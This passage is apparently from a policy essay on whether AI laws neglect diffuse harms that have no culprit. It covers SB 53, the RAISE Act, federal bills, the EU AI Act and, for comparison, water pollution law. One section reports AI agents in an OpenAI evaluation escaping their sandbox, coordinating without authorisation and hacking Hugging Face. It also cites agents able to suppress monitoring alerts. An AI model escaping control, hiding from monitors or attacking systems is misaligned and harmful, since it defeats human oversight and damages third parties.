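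But the threshold can't explain everything. Fraud can also cause enormous financial losses, yet experts put its chance of catastrophe at no more than 10% with mitigations. In a separate question that mentioned no threshold, all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most. Cyberattacks and weapons came first, chosen by 27%, and power centralisation came second, with 24%. The researchers also suspect that people can picture a security disaster more easily than a gradual economic shift, which would bias the ratings in the opposite direction, toward security disasters.

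The experts were specialists in AI risk rather than forecasters with a proven record, and specialists tend to assign higher probabilities to extreme outcomes. Each expert rated only familiar risks, so the figures for different risks come from different groups. Only 34 experts claimed expertise in environmental harm, and people who study it may be unusually worried about it. The difference between 11% and 12% therefore means very little. Still, the study makes it hard to argue that power centralisation is so much less serious than cyberattacks that it deserves one detailed document when cyberattacks have 48.

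### Counts that culprit bias does not predict

Some of Hung and colleagues' results fit the culprit-bias claim poorly. The risk they call "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states racing to deploy AI release unsafe systems, is structural, yet 251 documents mention it, more than mention fraud. Only 38 documents mention AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes, although a regulator could often trace such an AI to its developer. The same number mention environmental harm.

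Concern about China might explain the attention to competitive dynamics. The definition includes races between "state-like actors", and 415 of the 684 documents mention national security. A document that urges the United States to beat China is about a foreign adversary, even if it also describes a race. Under the scoring rules, such a document should count only if it discusses the danger of racing, but the model may have counted some that don't. The scoring did not record which countries each document named, so the published counts cannot show how many of the 251 are about China.

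Someone could settle this by reading the 251 documents and separating those about falling behind a rival from those about developers cutting corners. If most are about rivals, competitive dynamics would be evidence of a preference for harms with a foreign culprit rather than a counterexample. If most are about cutting corners, they would show that legislators can take an interest in a structural risk, though often a shallow one, since only 41 of the 251 documents cover the risk in detail.

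Bad intentions do not seem to attract much extra coverage either. Federal documents give detailed coverage to AI that is unreliable or lacks necessary abilities 71 times and to a lack of transparency 72 times, compared with 62 times for fraud. Of the documents that mention unfair discrimination by AI, 43% cover it in detail, the same share as for cyberattacks and weapons. If the strong reaction to deliberate harm in the blame experiments determined what federal documents cover, they should cover malicious users much more often than faulty products.

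A better explanation may be that officials write about risks for which they already have a legal model. Hung and colleagues note that risks fitting established regulatory categories, such as privacy and security, tend to get more attention. Gaps tend to appear where harms are complex, indirect or cumulative, or where responsibility is unclear. Diffuse harms usually have several of these features, so the counts cannot show whether the missing culprit matters more than the missing legal model.

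### What the document counts leave out

Hung and colleagues gave proposals the same weight as laws, and narrow bills the same weight as major executive actions. CSET counted 147 AI-related laws that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025, so most of the 684 documents are probably not acts of Congress. Introducing a bill takes a legislator little effort. If anger at scammers inspires many bills that never pass, the counts will overstate how much enacted law focuses on attributable harms.

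AGORA also leaves out most general laws, including unemployment insurance, competition law, and fraud laws that apply whether or not a scammer uses AI. This makes harms with an identifiable culprit and harms without one both look less regulated than they are, and nobody has worked out which kind it affects more.

Other laws can regulate a risk that AI policy documents rarely cover. Experts rated finance and insurance as extremely vulnerable to 17 of the 24 risks, including fraud, but only 20% of the federal documents that mention AI fraud also mention the sector. Banks nevertheless face extensive regulation under laws that aren't about AI. The same could be true of a data centre's environmental effects, since a power station that supplies it must follow pollution rules no matter who buys its electricity.

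Detailed coverage also does not guarantee protection, and the counts measure only how much officials and legislators write. Hung and colleagues describe documents that tell officials to draw up a plan for monitoring security weaknesses but give no criteria for judging the plan. Conversely, one short clause funding a large retraining programme could help more workers than several pages about inequality.

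The model's mistakes matter most for the risks that few documents cover. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that the model tends to find coverage where there is none when a text uses governance language. If it wrongly found a mention of each risk in 1% of the documents, there would be about seven false mentions per risk. That is a third of the 21 mentions for power centralisation but only 4% of the 160 for fraud. The Initiative also says the model identifies "governance failure" too poorly to support the finding that this risk is among the most covered.

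Such errors are unlikely to reverse the main result. The model would have to have missed 55 documents for inequality to have as much detailed coverage as fraud, and it is known to err toward overcounting. The exact ratios are unreliable, but federal documents about AI clearly cover misuse more than most diffuse harms. It would take a separate count to find out whether the same is true of state laws or other countries.

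### Why incident databases cannot settle the question

Another way to judge coverage would be to compare it with the harm AI has already done. The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project launched in November 2020, collects reports of harms and near misses. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) explains that the database was inspired by aviation, where public accident records have contributed to decades of safety improvements. But an air crash has a date, a location and a named aircraft, and specialists investigate it.

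Few recorded AI incidents involve diffuse harms. The AI Incident Database shows 988 incidents sorted into the seven broad groups that contain the 24 risks. Of these, 948 fall into the five groups covering misuse, system failures, discrimination, misinformation, and privacy and security. The other 40 fall into the two remaining groups, one for problems in how people use AI and one for socioeconomic and environmental harms. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* reports no more than three socioeconomic or environmental incidents in any year. Taken at face value, these counts suggest that diffuse harms barely exist, and that even seven detailed documents on inequality might be more than the problem warrants.

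The figures are low largely because of what counts as an incident. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) analysed the database using a CSET framework that requires a direct link between an AI system's behaviour and the harm. The invented fraud ring would meet this requirement and might appear as one incident or several. The hiring change would not appear, because nobody could name the system, the date or the victims, even though it harmed people just as much. The paper gives AI's energy use and the effects of AI companions on human relationships as real examples of harms that rarely occur as separate incidents.

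The database does include some harms that nobody intended. Amazon's search engine ranked products that spread misinformation about vaccines above those with accurate information. Hoffmann calls this "integration harm", because the system worked as designed but did damage in the setting where the company used it. Researchers could record this harm because they could audit one company's product, but they could not audit a labour market in the same way.

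The database also depends on press coverage, so it over-represents stories that attract attention, and Hoffmann suspects that it under-represents integration harm compared with misuse. If people are drawn to stories with a villain, the database will have the same culprit bias that researchers might want to use it to detect. The MIT AI Risk Initiative finds that the share of incidents caused intentionally has risen every year since 2021, which could mean that misuse is becoming more common or that journalists have become more interested in it.

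The classification also loses information. *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (Michaels, Saeri and Slattery, 2026) points out that each incident goes into a single group even when it involves several kinds of harm. If scheduling software discriminated against some workers and made everyone's shifts worse, the database would show only one of those problems.

More reports would improve the record of scams and faulty products, but they would not reveal a slow fall in entry-level pay. Payroll records, electricity readings and market shares are better sources for finding diffuse harms, although researchers would still have to work out how much of any change AI caused.

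## Whom AI laws and bills hold responsible

The counts of federal documents show which risks officials write about, but not who has to act on them. A law can mention harm to society and still place every duty on one company, or impose no duties at all. Most of the prominent AI laws and bills target a foreign adversary, a malicious user or a single firm.

The hiring change is a test for all of them. Suppose it grows until it costs workers billions of dollars, while every employer and developer continues to act lawfully. A law would require someone to act only if it covered both lawful conduct and harm that builds up from many sources. Many AI laws cover lawful conduct, because they place duties on companies that have done nothing wrong, but far fewer cover cumulative harm.

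### Foreign adversaries

Since October 2022, exporters have needed a licence to send the most advanced AI chips from the United States to China. The rule applies even if the buyer has done nothing wrong and the shipment is harmless by itself. American officials worry about the total computing power that Chinese companies and armed forces could accumulate. If 5,000 buyers each imported 20 chips, China would gain 100,000 chips, and cancelling any one order would barely change the total. Export controls therefore cover lawful conduct and cumulative harm, but only when the harm accumulates in a rival country.

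This counts against the argument that cumulative harms are too hard to regulate. Officials restricted thousands of small contributions without proof that any one of them would do damage. It helped that only a few companies make advanced chips and that inspectors can count them. But officials might be able to regulate the hiring change in a similar way, through the few developers that supply employers with AI.

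Even so, the latest dispute over these controls, which concern China's total computing power, has centred on what one executive knew. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes hearings in early December 2026 at which members of both parties attacked Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Huang denied knowing that chips were reaching China through a company called Megaspeed, and one representative accused him of "very willful blindness".

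Some restrictions apply to Chinese AI models. Texas, New York and Virginia barred the chatbot DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025, less than a year after Congress passed its law against Chinese ownership of TikTok. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies that use open-weight Chinese models, which companies can download and run on their own computers. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) cites two of the report's examples, Airbnb and DoorDash. The chairs recommend barring these models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, but this is not law.

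The chairs are describing something close to a diffuse harm. Each company chooses a model that is cheap and works well, and the chairs warn that dependence grows until removing the models would take years. If the same companies came to depend on one American developer, switching might be just as hard, but the proposed ban would not apply. Treating the two cases differently is partly reasonable, because a hostile government could exploit models inside American systems. But a dominant supplier of any nationality could also raise its prices or stop supporting its product, with much the same effect on the companies that relied on it.

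China's government proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreign customers' use of them through apps or websites. It also exempts technology that is already public. Like the American controls, the draft restricts transfers that would otherwise be lawful. The hiring change involves no transfer to a foreign rival, so neither country's controls would require anyone to act on it.

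### Malicious users

A fraud ring that clones voices breaks ordinary fraud laws, and regulators have added some rules specific to AI. In February 2024, the US Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial under a 1991 law on automated calls, so callers generally need the recipient's consent to use them. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. It also requires online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

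Other countries also concentrate on users. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the rules of 19 countries and the EU, none of which hosts a frontier AI developer. Prohibitions restricted what someone does with an AI system nearly four times as often as they restricted what the system can do. For example, a 2026 Brazilian electoral rule applies to whoever distributes synthetic campaign material, not to the developer of the model that produced it.

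Rules like these fail the test because they require an offence. A fraud law does not need to cover hiring, but this requirement matters more for harms in the same area that involve no offence. If advertisers, comedians and campaigners all publish lawful synthetic videos, people may stop believing genuine recordings, and neither prosecutors nor platforms would have an unlawful video to act against.

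Safeguards against weapons misuse instead place duties on the developer before anything has happened, because punishing a terrorist after an epidemic would not bring back the victims. These duties apply to companies that have acted lawfully, but their only purpose is to guard against someone else breaking the law. Of the risk assessment provisions that Schwab and colleagues reviewed, eleven cover help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Six of these apply before a model's release, and five of the six are in EU instruments. Only two provisions in the whole study mention the most direct test, which measures how much a model adds to what a person could already do.

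### One developer and a single incident

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. All developers covered by the law must report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. Other governments may learn from how California applies the law, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes California's choices as important well beyond the state.

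AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the definition on which most of these duties depend. A catastrophic risk is "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must be one "arising from a single incident involving a frontier model", and the model must do at least one of three things:

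- give expert-level help to someone creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The reference to a single incident excludes some harms that otherwise fit the definition. Suppose an AI agent escapes its users' control 30 times and seriously injures two people each time. It has injured 60 people, but no incident comes close to the threshold. Schwab and colleagues cite Gomez and co-authors, who compared SB 53 with the EU's rules in 2026 and found no mechanism for adding up related incidents that each fall below the threshold, and no duty to report near misses.

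An earlier draft of SB 53 was broader in this respect. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, it covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", although it required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries. If an AI agent stole $20 million from each of 60 banks over several months, for a total of $1.2 billion, the draft would probably have covered the thefts as one course of conduct. Under the enacted law, a developer could argue that they were 60 incidents. Legislators may have chosen the narrower wording because a single incident is easier to identify.

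Even the draft would not have covered the hiring change, because a course of conduct normally means repeated acts by the same actor or group, not similar decisions by 5,000 separate employers. If the wage losses reached $2 billion, they would still not come from a single incident, and no AI would have helped to make a weapon, committed what would be a crime or escaped anyone's control. Wages that young people never had the chance to earn are also probably not "property", though the law defines that term broadly. Deleting the words "single incident" would therefore make little difference to diffuse economic harm.

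SB 53's annual reviews are unlikely to widen the range of harms it covers. By 1 January 2027 and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, which determine the companies the law covers. The department does not have to review the definition of catastrophic risk, which determines the harms covered.

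There is a good case for keeping the law narrow. An AI developer can test whether its model helps people make weapons, but it may know no better than anyone else how thousands of customers will change their hiring. Requiring it to predict the labour market might produce long reports of little value. SB 53 is also meant to be only part of California's AI policy. The narrow definition becomes a problem only if legislators elsewhere copy it and then treat the risks of AI as covered.

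### New York's act and three federal proposals

California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws that centre on transparency, safety plans and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. New York's RAISE Act originally treated harm slightly differently, in that the bill legislators passed in June 2025 set a threshold of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but did not require the harm to come from a single incident.

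That bill would have allowed prosecutors to add up some related harms. But the harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from an AI that acted without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The hiring change involves neither. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

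Congress has not passed a comparable law. Over the summer of 2026, 11 AI bills cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). By 4 December, Hashim and colleagues had counted three serious proposals on frontier AI. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

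| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main sponsors** | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| **Status** | Revised bill | New bill | Discussion draft |
| **Who checks the models** | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| **Conditions for release** | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Government safety standards |

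The proposals have become stricter in a few months. The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, was meant to prevent a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), but none of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws. They would still apply to one developer and its models at a time, and none of the powers that Hashim and colleagues describe would require anyone to examine the combined effects of many companies' products.

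Legislators may worry about diffuse harm and still choose remedies of this kind. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Senator Schiff warned of disruption to the economy and everyday life as well as "rogue collusive AI agents". The MONITOR Act would license individual models. A licensing officer could refuse a model that attacks computer networks, but would have no obvious reason to refuse one because it is good at junior office work.

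The SAFE AI Act is a partial exception, because it would let the government slow the race between developers even if none of them had broken a rule. CAISI, a centre in the Commerce Department, could make companies set and respect "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or keep a given level of human oversight. If several developers would all prefer to move more slowly but each expects to lose customers by slowing down alone, a common limit would solve that problem, at least among the companies it covers.

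This comes closer to passing the test than anything else in the three proposals. It would cover lawful conduct and at least one structural risk. It might also delay the tools behind the hiring change, but only as a side effect, since it is aimed at loss of control over AI, not job losses. Most of the act's measures would take 18 months to take effect.

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models do unintended things that harm other people. Like strict liability, this would not help a graduate who cannot connect a lost job to a particular model. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a separate House draft that would make it easier to sue developers but presumably would not help that graduate either.

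The most detailed American laws and proposals place their duties on developers, whether or not anyone has bad intentions, although the blame experiments suggested that adversaries and malicious users would attract much more effort than careless firms. Calabresi's principle explains this choice better than anger does, since a developer can often prevent misuse more cheaply than the police can. Intention still matters in these laws, because the developer often has to guard against a terrorist or a thief. The principle also allows a duty to prevent harm that nobody intends, but legislators have applied it much less to the combined effects of many companies' products.

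### Hundreds of agents and one defendant

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an environment that was supposed to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another without authorisation and about 700 had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, 2026).

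For a court, the number of owners matters more than the number of agents. No single agent passes the but-for test, because the other 699 would probably have been enough. But OpenAI ran all of them, and the break-in would not have happened without its evaluation. If 70 companies had each run ten of the agents, removing any one company would have left 690, and the test might have identified nobody.

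California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face hack. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state alleges that OpenAI developed and tested its technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public" (AFP, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack*). It also calls the hack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). No court has yet ruled on these claims.

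The incident shows how narrow SB 53's definition is. The agents carried out a cyberattack and evaded their developer's control, two of the three kinds of conduct the definition lists. But Boone's account includes no deaths and no damage near $1 billion. Bonta's claims of deception and public nuisance do not depend on those thresholds.

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the whole community shares, so the state can sue without a list of individual victims. California's courts have applied the idea to cumulative harm. In *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017), an appeal court held three companies responsible for promoting lead paint for use inside homes although they knew it was dangerous. The claimants did not have to prove whose paint was in which house. Public nuisance works better than an ordinary claim for damages when many parties contribute to a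 harm, but each party's conduct must still be unreasonable, so it would not help against 5,000 employers who had each made a sensible decision.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri objected that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. Suppose five developers each have an independent 10% chance per year of a similar incident. The chance of at least one incident in a year is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. If a court order eliminated the risk at one developer, the chance would fall only to 1 − 0.9^4, or about 34%. The order might also frighten the other four into improving their safeguards, but industry-wide rules would do this more reliably.

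Even so, OpenAI's agents did the damage, and a court can only judge conduct that has happened, so the suit was not unfair merely because competitors might have had the same accident. Unlike the prosecution after the Uber crash, it also targets the company rather than the employee closest to the accident. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office, describes an earlier suit in which Florida accuses both the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of concealing serious risks from ChatGPT's users, including children.

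Some of Bonta's evidence came from OpenAI. Boone reports that the complaint cites the company's disclosure that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A company that published less would have given the state less evidence, so if disclosure remains voluntary, lawsuits like this could punish openness. SB 53 reduces the problem by requiring all large frontier developers to publish information about their risks, although it lets them redact trade secrets.

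### Europe's wider definition

The EU's AI Act is the strongest evidence that legislators can address AI harms that have no identifiable culprit. Its definition of systemic risk includes harm to society as a whole and does not require a crime, a single incident or a minimum number of deaths. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and mitigate such risks even if everyone involved has acted lawfully. These duties have applied since August 2025.

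Unlike the definition, the Code of Practice singles out four risks that every provider signing it must assess: weapons, loss of control, hacking and manipulation. Two of these usually involve a malicious user, and all four involve something that a particular model does. The four do not include the effects of many companies adopting AI at the same time.

For other risks, providers consider possible harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and then decide for themselves which risks are systemic. The Code's examples include major accidents, threats to economic security and the concentration of power. The Code therefore allows for diffuse harms, but it lets the provider decide whether they deserve a full assessment, and a company has little reason to conclude that its own commercial success is a risk to society.

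The AI Act only partly passes the test. If five developers supply the 5,000 employers equally, each could truthfully report that entry-level pay would fall even without its model, and nobody would have assessed the combined effect. The loss also might not count as a risk "specific" to the capabilities of the most advanced models, since simpler software might do much of the same work.

The Code also has less legal force than its detail suggests. Schwab and colleagues explain that providers may use it to demonstrate compliance, but only harmonised European standards create a legal presumption of compliance. No such standard exists yet for general-purpose models. The Digital Omnibus, a recent package of amendments, removed the European Commission's power to extend a code to companies that had not signed it. Every provider of a covered model must still assess systemic risk, but only signatories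 are bound by the Code's detailed instructions. The EU's Digital Services Act imposes a similar duty on very large online platforms.

### How far other countries require assessment

Of the 20 jurisdictions in the study by Schwab and colleagues, 16 have at least one provision on assessing the risks that general-purpose AI poses to a whole sector or society. Only Korea, Brazil, the EU and Australia have put any such provision into binding law. Only the EU and Korea have binding rules that are in force, apply across the economy and cover the companies that provide the models. Brazil's binding rules cover courts and election material, and Australia's cover online services.

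Unlike SB 53, Korea's Framework Act does not name weapons or loss of control. Its risk categories include critical infrastructure, public health, fundamental rights and financial stability. Financial instability can easily arise from the combined actions of many firms that each act lawfully. But the Act's duties apply to individual AI businesses, so the problem of adding up their effects remains, as it does in Europe.

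The topics of these provisions do not fit a simple version of culprit bias. Across the 20 jurisdictions, 15 provisions concern threats to democracy or the manipulation of society, compared with 11 on weapons and 11 on loss of control. Another 21 each concern fundamental rights and cybersecurity. Only five concern the concentration of power, which also has a low count in American federal documents. Schwab and colleagues left out defence and national security, so their figures probably understate how much attention governments pay to adversaries.

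About 46% of the assessment provisions give the task to a government body, and Britain has a third of these. Officials can study a risk without deciding that anyone caused it, so this approach suits diffuse harm better than a duty on developers does. Britain's competition authority, for example, has committed to monitoring partnerships between AI companies to understand the structure of the market. It can do so even if every partnership is lawful, so the commitment passes the test for that particular harm, but the commitment does not require any company to change its behaviour.

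*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report from the China-based World Internet Conference, recommends a similar division of labour. It treats crime, false information and failures of critical systems as the most pressing concerns. It says effects on employment and education build up gradually, and recommends sustained monitoring and early adjustment for such risks. Treating them differently is sensible because there is more time to respond. But the report's main proposals for international cooperation concern model evaluations, verification of safety commitments, incident reporting, agents and open models, and training. Better incident reporting, for example, would reveal little about entry-level jobs.

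Even good risk assessments are of limited use if nobody can combine them. According to Schwab and colleagues, fewer than a quarter of the provisions on risk assessment require anyone to share the results with a named authority, and 65% expressly do not. If five developers each wrote a report on their customers' hiring and kept it to themselves, no official would see that five small effects added up to a large one. The EU is better placed because developers that sign the Code must send their risk reports to its AI Office. Officials there could compare the reports to look for a combined effect, but only if the developers had chosen to write about employment.

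## Water, air and climate regulation

Long before AI was a concern, environmental regulators dealt with harms that build up from many lawful contributions. American water law started with the polluters that inspectors could find, and more than fifty years later it still has little control over the rest. Air law and the treaty that protects the ozone layer have worked much better against equally diffuse harms.

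### Pipes and fields

Under the Clean Water Act of 1972, a point source is a pipe, ditch or other distinct outlet, such as a factory drain. Its owner needs a permit, which limits how much of each pollutant may enter the water. The act requires no federal permit for nonpoint source pollution, which runs off land or arrives from many places, such as fertiliser that rain washes off fields. Since 1987, the federal government has instead given states grants for voluntary projects, such as fencing cattle out of streams.

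There are practical reasons to treat farms differently. An inspector can fit a meter to a pipe, but runoff depends on the weather, the slope, the soil and what the farmer spread last month, and it mixes with the neighbours' runoff on its way to the river. Yet the act's definition of a point source expressly excludes water that returns from irrigated fields, even if it leaves through a pipe. Inspectors could find that pipe as easily as a factory's, so Congress probably had other reasons, such as the political strength of farmers.

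States must also set standards for the water itself, based on uses such as fishing and drinking. These are ambient standards, which limit the condition of the shared environment, whoever caused that condition. If a lake fails its standard, the state has to calculate a total maximum daily load, the most of a pollutant that the lake can receive and still pass. The state then divides this amount:

total maximum daily load = point-source allocations + nonpoint allocations + margin of safety

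The margin of safety allows for uncertainty about how the pollutant affects the water. For example, if a lake can take 100 kg of phosphorus a day, the state might reserve 10 kg as the margin.

| | Before the plan (kg a day) | Allocation (kg a day) | After the plan (kg a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sewage works | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Food factory | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Runoff from farms | 120 | 60 | 108 |
| Margin of safety | – | 10 | – |
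| **Total** | **180** | **100** | **138** |

The sewage works and the factory halve their discharges and comply fully with their permits. Some farmers volunteer to help, which reduces runoff by 10%. The lake still receives 38 kg a day too much, and stricter permits cannot solve the problem because the farms would exceed the limit even if both plants closed.

If 200 farms contribute equally, each adds about half a kilogram a day, so none would pass the but-for test. The calculation divides a total among the farms, so nobody has to prove which one spoiled the lake. But the state lacks the power to make the farms keep to their shares.

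The arrangement can also be expensive. Lee Thomas, then head of the EPA, said in EPA Journal's *Environmental Risk* (1987) that the last 5% of pollution control is usually the most difficult and costly. A state that can only tighten permits may have to demand that last 5% from a sewage works while much cheaper measures on farms remain optional.

### How often the targets were met

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined how such plans had turned out in *Clean Water Act* (2013). It surveyed the responsible state officials about a representative sample of 191 daily loads that were at least five years old, and received replies about 177. Where the officials knew the outcome, point sources had met their allocations in 83% of cases and nonpoint sources in only 20%.

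However, officials could not give an outcome for 36% of the point-source targets or 48% of the nonpoint ones. Confirmed successes therefore made up about 53% of all point-source targets (83% of 64%) and 10% of all nonpoint targets (20% of 52%). If all the unknown nonpoint targets had been met, the nonpoint success rate would be 58%. The gap would disappear only if nearly all the unknown nonpoint cases were successes and nearly all the unknown point-source cases were failures, which is unlikely.

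The officials said the main reason for the difference was that people had carried out few or none of the planned measures against runoff. They said willing landowners helped, or would have helped, in 98% of cases, but such landowners were present in only 36%. Only 14% of the plans had enough money. Some plans did not specify what anyone should do, including one from South Dakota that identified neither the required measures nor who should take them.

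These figures measure results, but culprit bias is a claim about effort, and permits might simply work better on factories than any rule could on farms. The history of attempts to strengthen the law is better evidence of effort. When Congress created the voluntary programme in 1987, some members called it a starting point, to be changed if water quality did not improve significantly. In 2000 the EPA issued a rule that would have required states to show that runoff would fall. Congress stopped the agency from spending money on the rule, and the EPA withdrew it in 2002. GAO suggested in 2013 that Congress reconsider the voluntary approach, but closed the suggestion in 2017 because nothing had happened. As of December 2023, the EPA still had no plans for stronger rules.

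Congress therefore knew about the problem and had remedies available. It may have done so little because of farm lobbying, or because many voters sympathize with farmers, who do not intend any harm. The case is not enough to tell these explanations apart, but it is evidence against the idea that diffuse harms go unregulated only because nobody notices them.

Voluntary projects helped restore more than 350 water bodies between 2000 and an earlier GAO review, although 28% of projects missed at least one objective. But the EPA has estimated that at past rates of funding and restoration, it would take more than 1,000 years to restore all the waters that nonpoint pollution now impairs.

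Recent data show that the pollution is still widespread. *EPA Water Report Flags Nutrient Pollution* (Jones, 2026) reports that the EPA's latest national inventory, with data through 2022, found excessive phosphorus in 42% of river and stream miles and 45% of lakes. The EPA's *National River and Streams Assessment 2018-19 Key Findings* rated 47% of river and stream miles as in poor biological condition, based on counts of small animals such as insect larvae and snails. *Pesticide pollution in Midwest and Great Plains rivers is getting worse* (Llopis-Jepsen, 2026) describes a decade-long study that found pesticide pollution rising in those regions.

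Official lists of impaired waters are a poor guide to trends because they grow when states assess more waters. For its latest report, Pennsylvania's environmental agency (Pennsylvania DEP, 2026) assessed more than 10,000 additional miles of rivers and streams and added 852 impaired miles to its list, some of which may have been polluted for decades.

Iowa legislators have proposed a bill that would require officials to determine which animals bacteria came from before listing a river segment as impaired. The officials say the technology to do this does not exist, according to Storm Lake Radio's *DNR Flags 700‑Plus Impaired Waterways in 2026 Draft Report*. Little Village, an Iowa magazine, reports that about 51% of the more than 1,100 river segments the state assessed were impaired, most of them by bacteria. The bill would thus require a culprit for recording this pollution as well as for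 punishing it. A similar rule for AI would stop a statistics agency from reporting a fall in entry-level hiring until it knew whose software had caused it.

### Expert rankings and agency priorities

Testing the culprit-bias claim requires comparing effort and severity across many problems, not just water. The EPA attempted such a comparison in *Unfinished Business* (1987), for which about 75 of its managers and experts ranked 31 environmental problems by the risk that remained under existing controls. They ranked the problems separately for cancer, other health effects, damage to ecosystems, and what they called welfare effects, such as damage to materials.

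In *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency* (1987), Morgenstern, who directed the EPA's policy analysis, compares the rankings with the agency's efforts and finds large mismatches in both directions.

| Relatively high risk, low effort | Medium or low risk, high effort |
|---|---|
| Indoor radon and other indoor air pollution | Abandoned hazardous waste sites (Superfund) |
| Global warming | Active hazardous waste sites |
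| Thinning of the ozone layer | Underground storage tanks |
| Pesticides, consumer products and chemicals at work | Municipal waste sites |

The EPA's Superfund programme cleans up abandoned waste sites and makes the companies responsible pay where it can find them. Congress created it in 1980 after the scandal at Love Canal in New York State, where homes and a school stood on and around buried chemical waste. Experts accepted that some sites were very dangerous, but few people lived close enough to be harmed.

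The public saw the matter differently. Frederick Allen, another EPA policy official, describes polls in EPA Journal in which 76% of people called chemical waste disposal a "most serious" environmental problem, but only 16% thought toxic waste was close enough to their homes to threaten their health. Across the 31 problems, the EPA's priorities were closer to public opinion than to the experts' rankings.

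Allen came close to stating the culprit-bias claim. He listed an identifiable "scapegoat" among the reasons people worried about waste sites. By contrast, it was hard to find anyone to blame for indoor air pollution, which came from familiar and generally accepted sources. He thought the public ranked global warming low partly because it had many causes, was far in the future, and was something people generally knew little about.

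But Allen also gave reasons that have little to do with blame. Waste sites intrude on people who never agreed to them and see no benefit, and polluted groundwater can stay polluted for a very long time. Blame also doesn't explain some of the rankings well. Dangerous consumer products usually have a manufacturer and workers exposed to chemicals have an employer, yet the EPA put little effort into either problem, partly because product safety belonged to another agency.

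The rankings do not prove that the EPA should have moved its money. A risk can be low because an agency has worked hard on it, as Morgenstern acknowledges for pollution from factories and sewage works, and cutting that work would let the risk rise again. This explanation is weaker for waste sites, where the remaining risk appeared low even without much past effort. The experts also had to use judgment to fill large gaps in the data, and they did not study how much any risk could be reduced or at what cost.

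Morgenstern still suspected that the agency should put more effort into the neglected problems. He argued that the first steps against a serious risk tend to be the most cost-effective, and that research and public education were probably worthwhile even where ordinary regulation would not work. This partly answers the objection that governments neglect diffuse harms because they have no remedy for them.

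The EPA's scientific advisers later reviewed the exercise in *Reducing Risk* (1990), which concludes that the agency's spending on different problems had correlated little with the risks they posed. The advisers warned that many of the remaining problems came from the cumulative effects of everyday activities, and that controls on chimneys, exhausts and sewers would not be enough. They recommended market incentives, among other tools. But comparing risks was also political, and opponents of strict rules later cited *Unfinished Business* to argue that every environmental protection should pass a cost-benefit test.

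### Ambient standards for air

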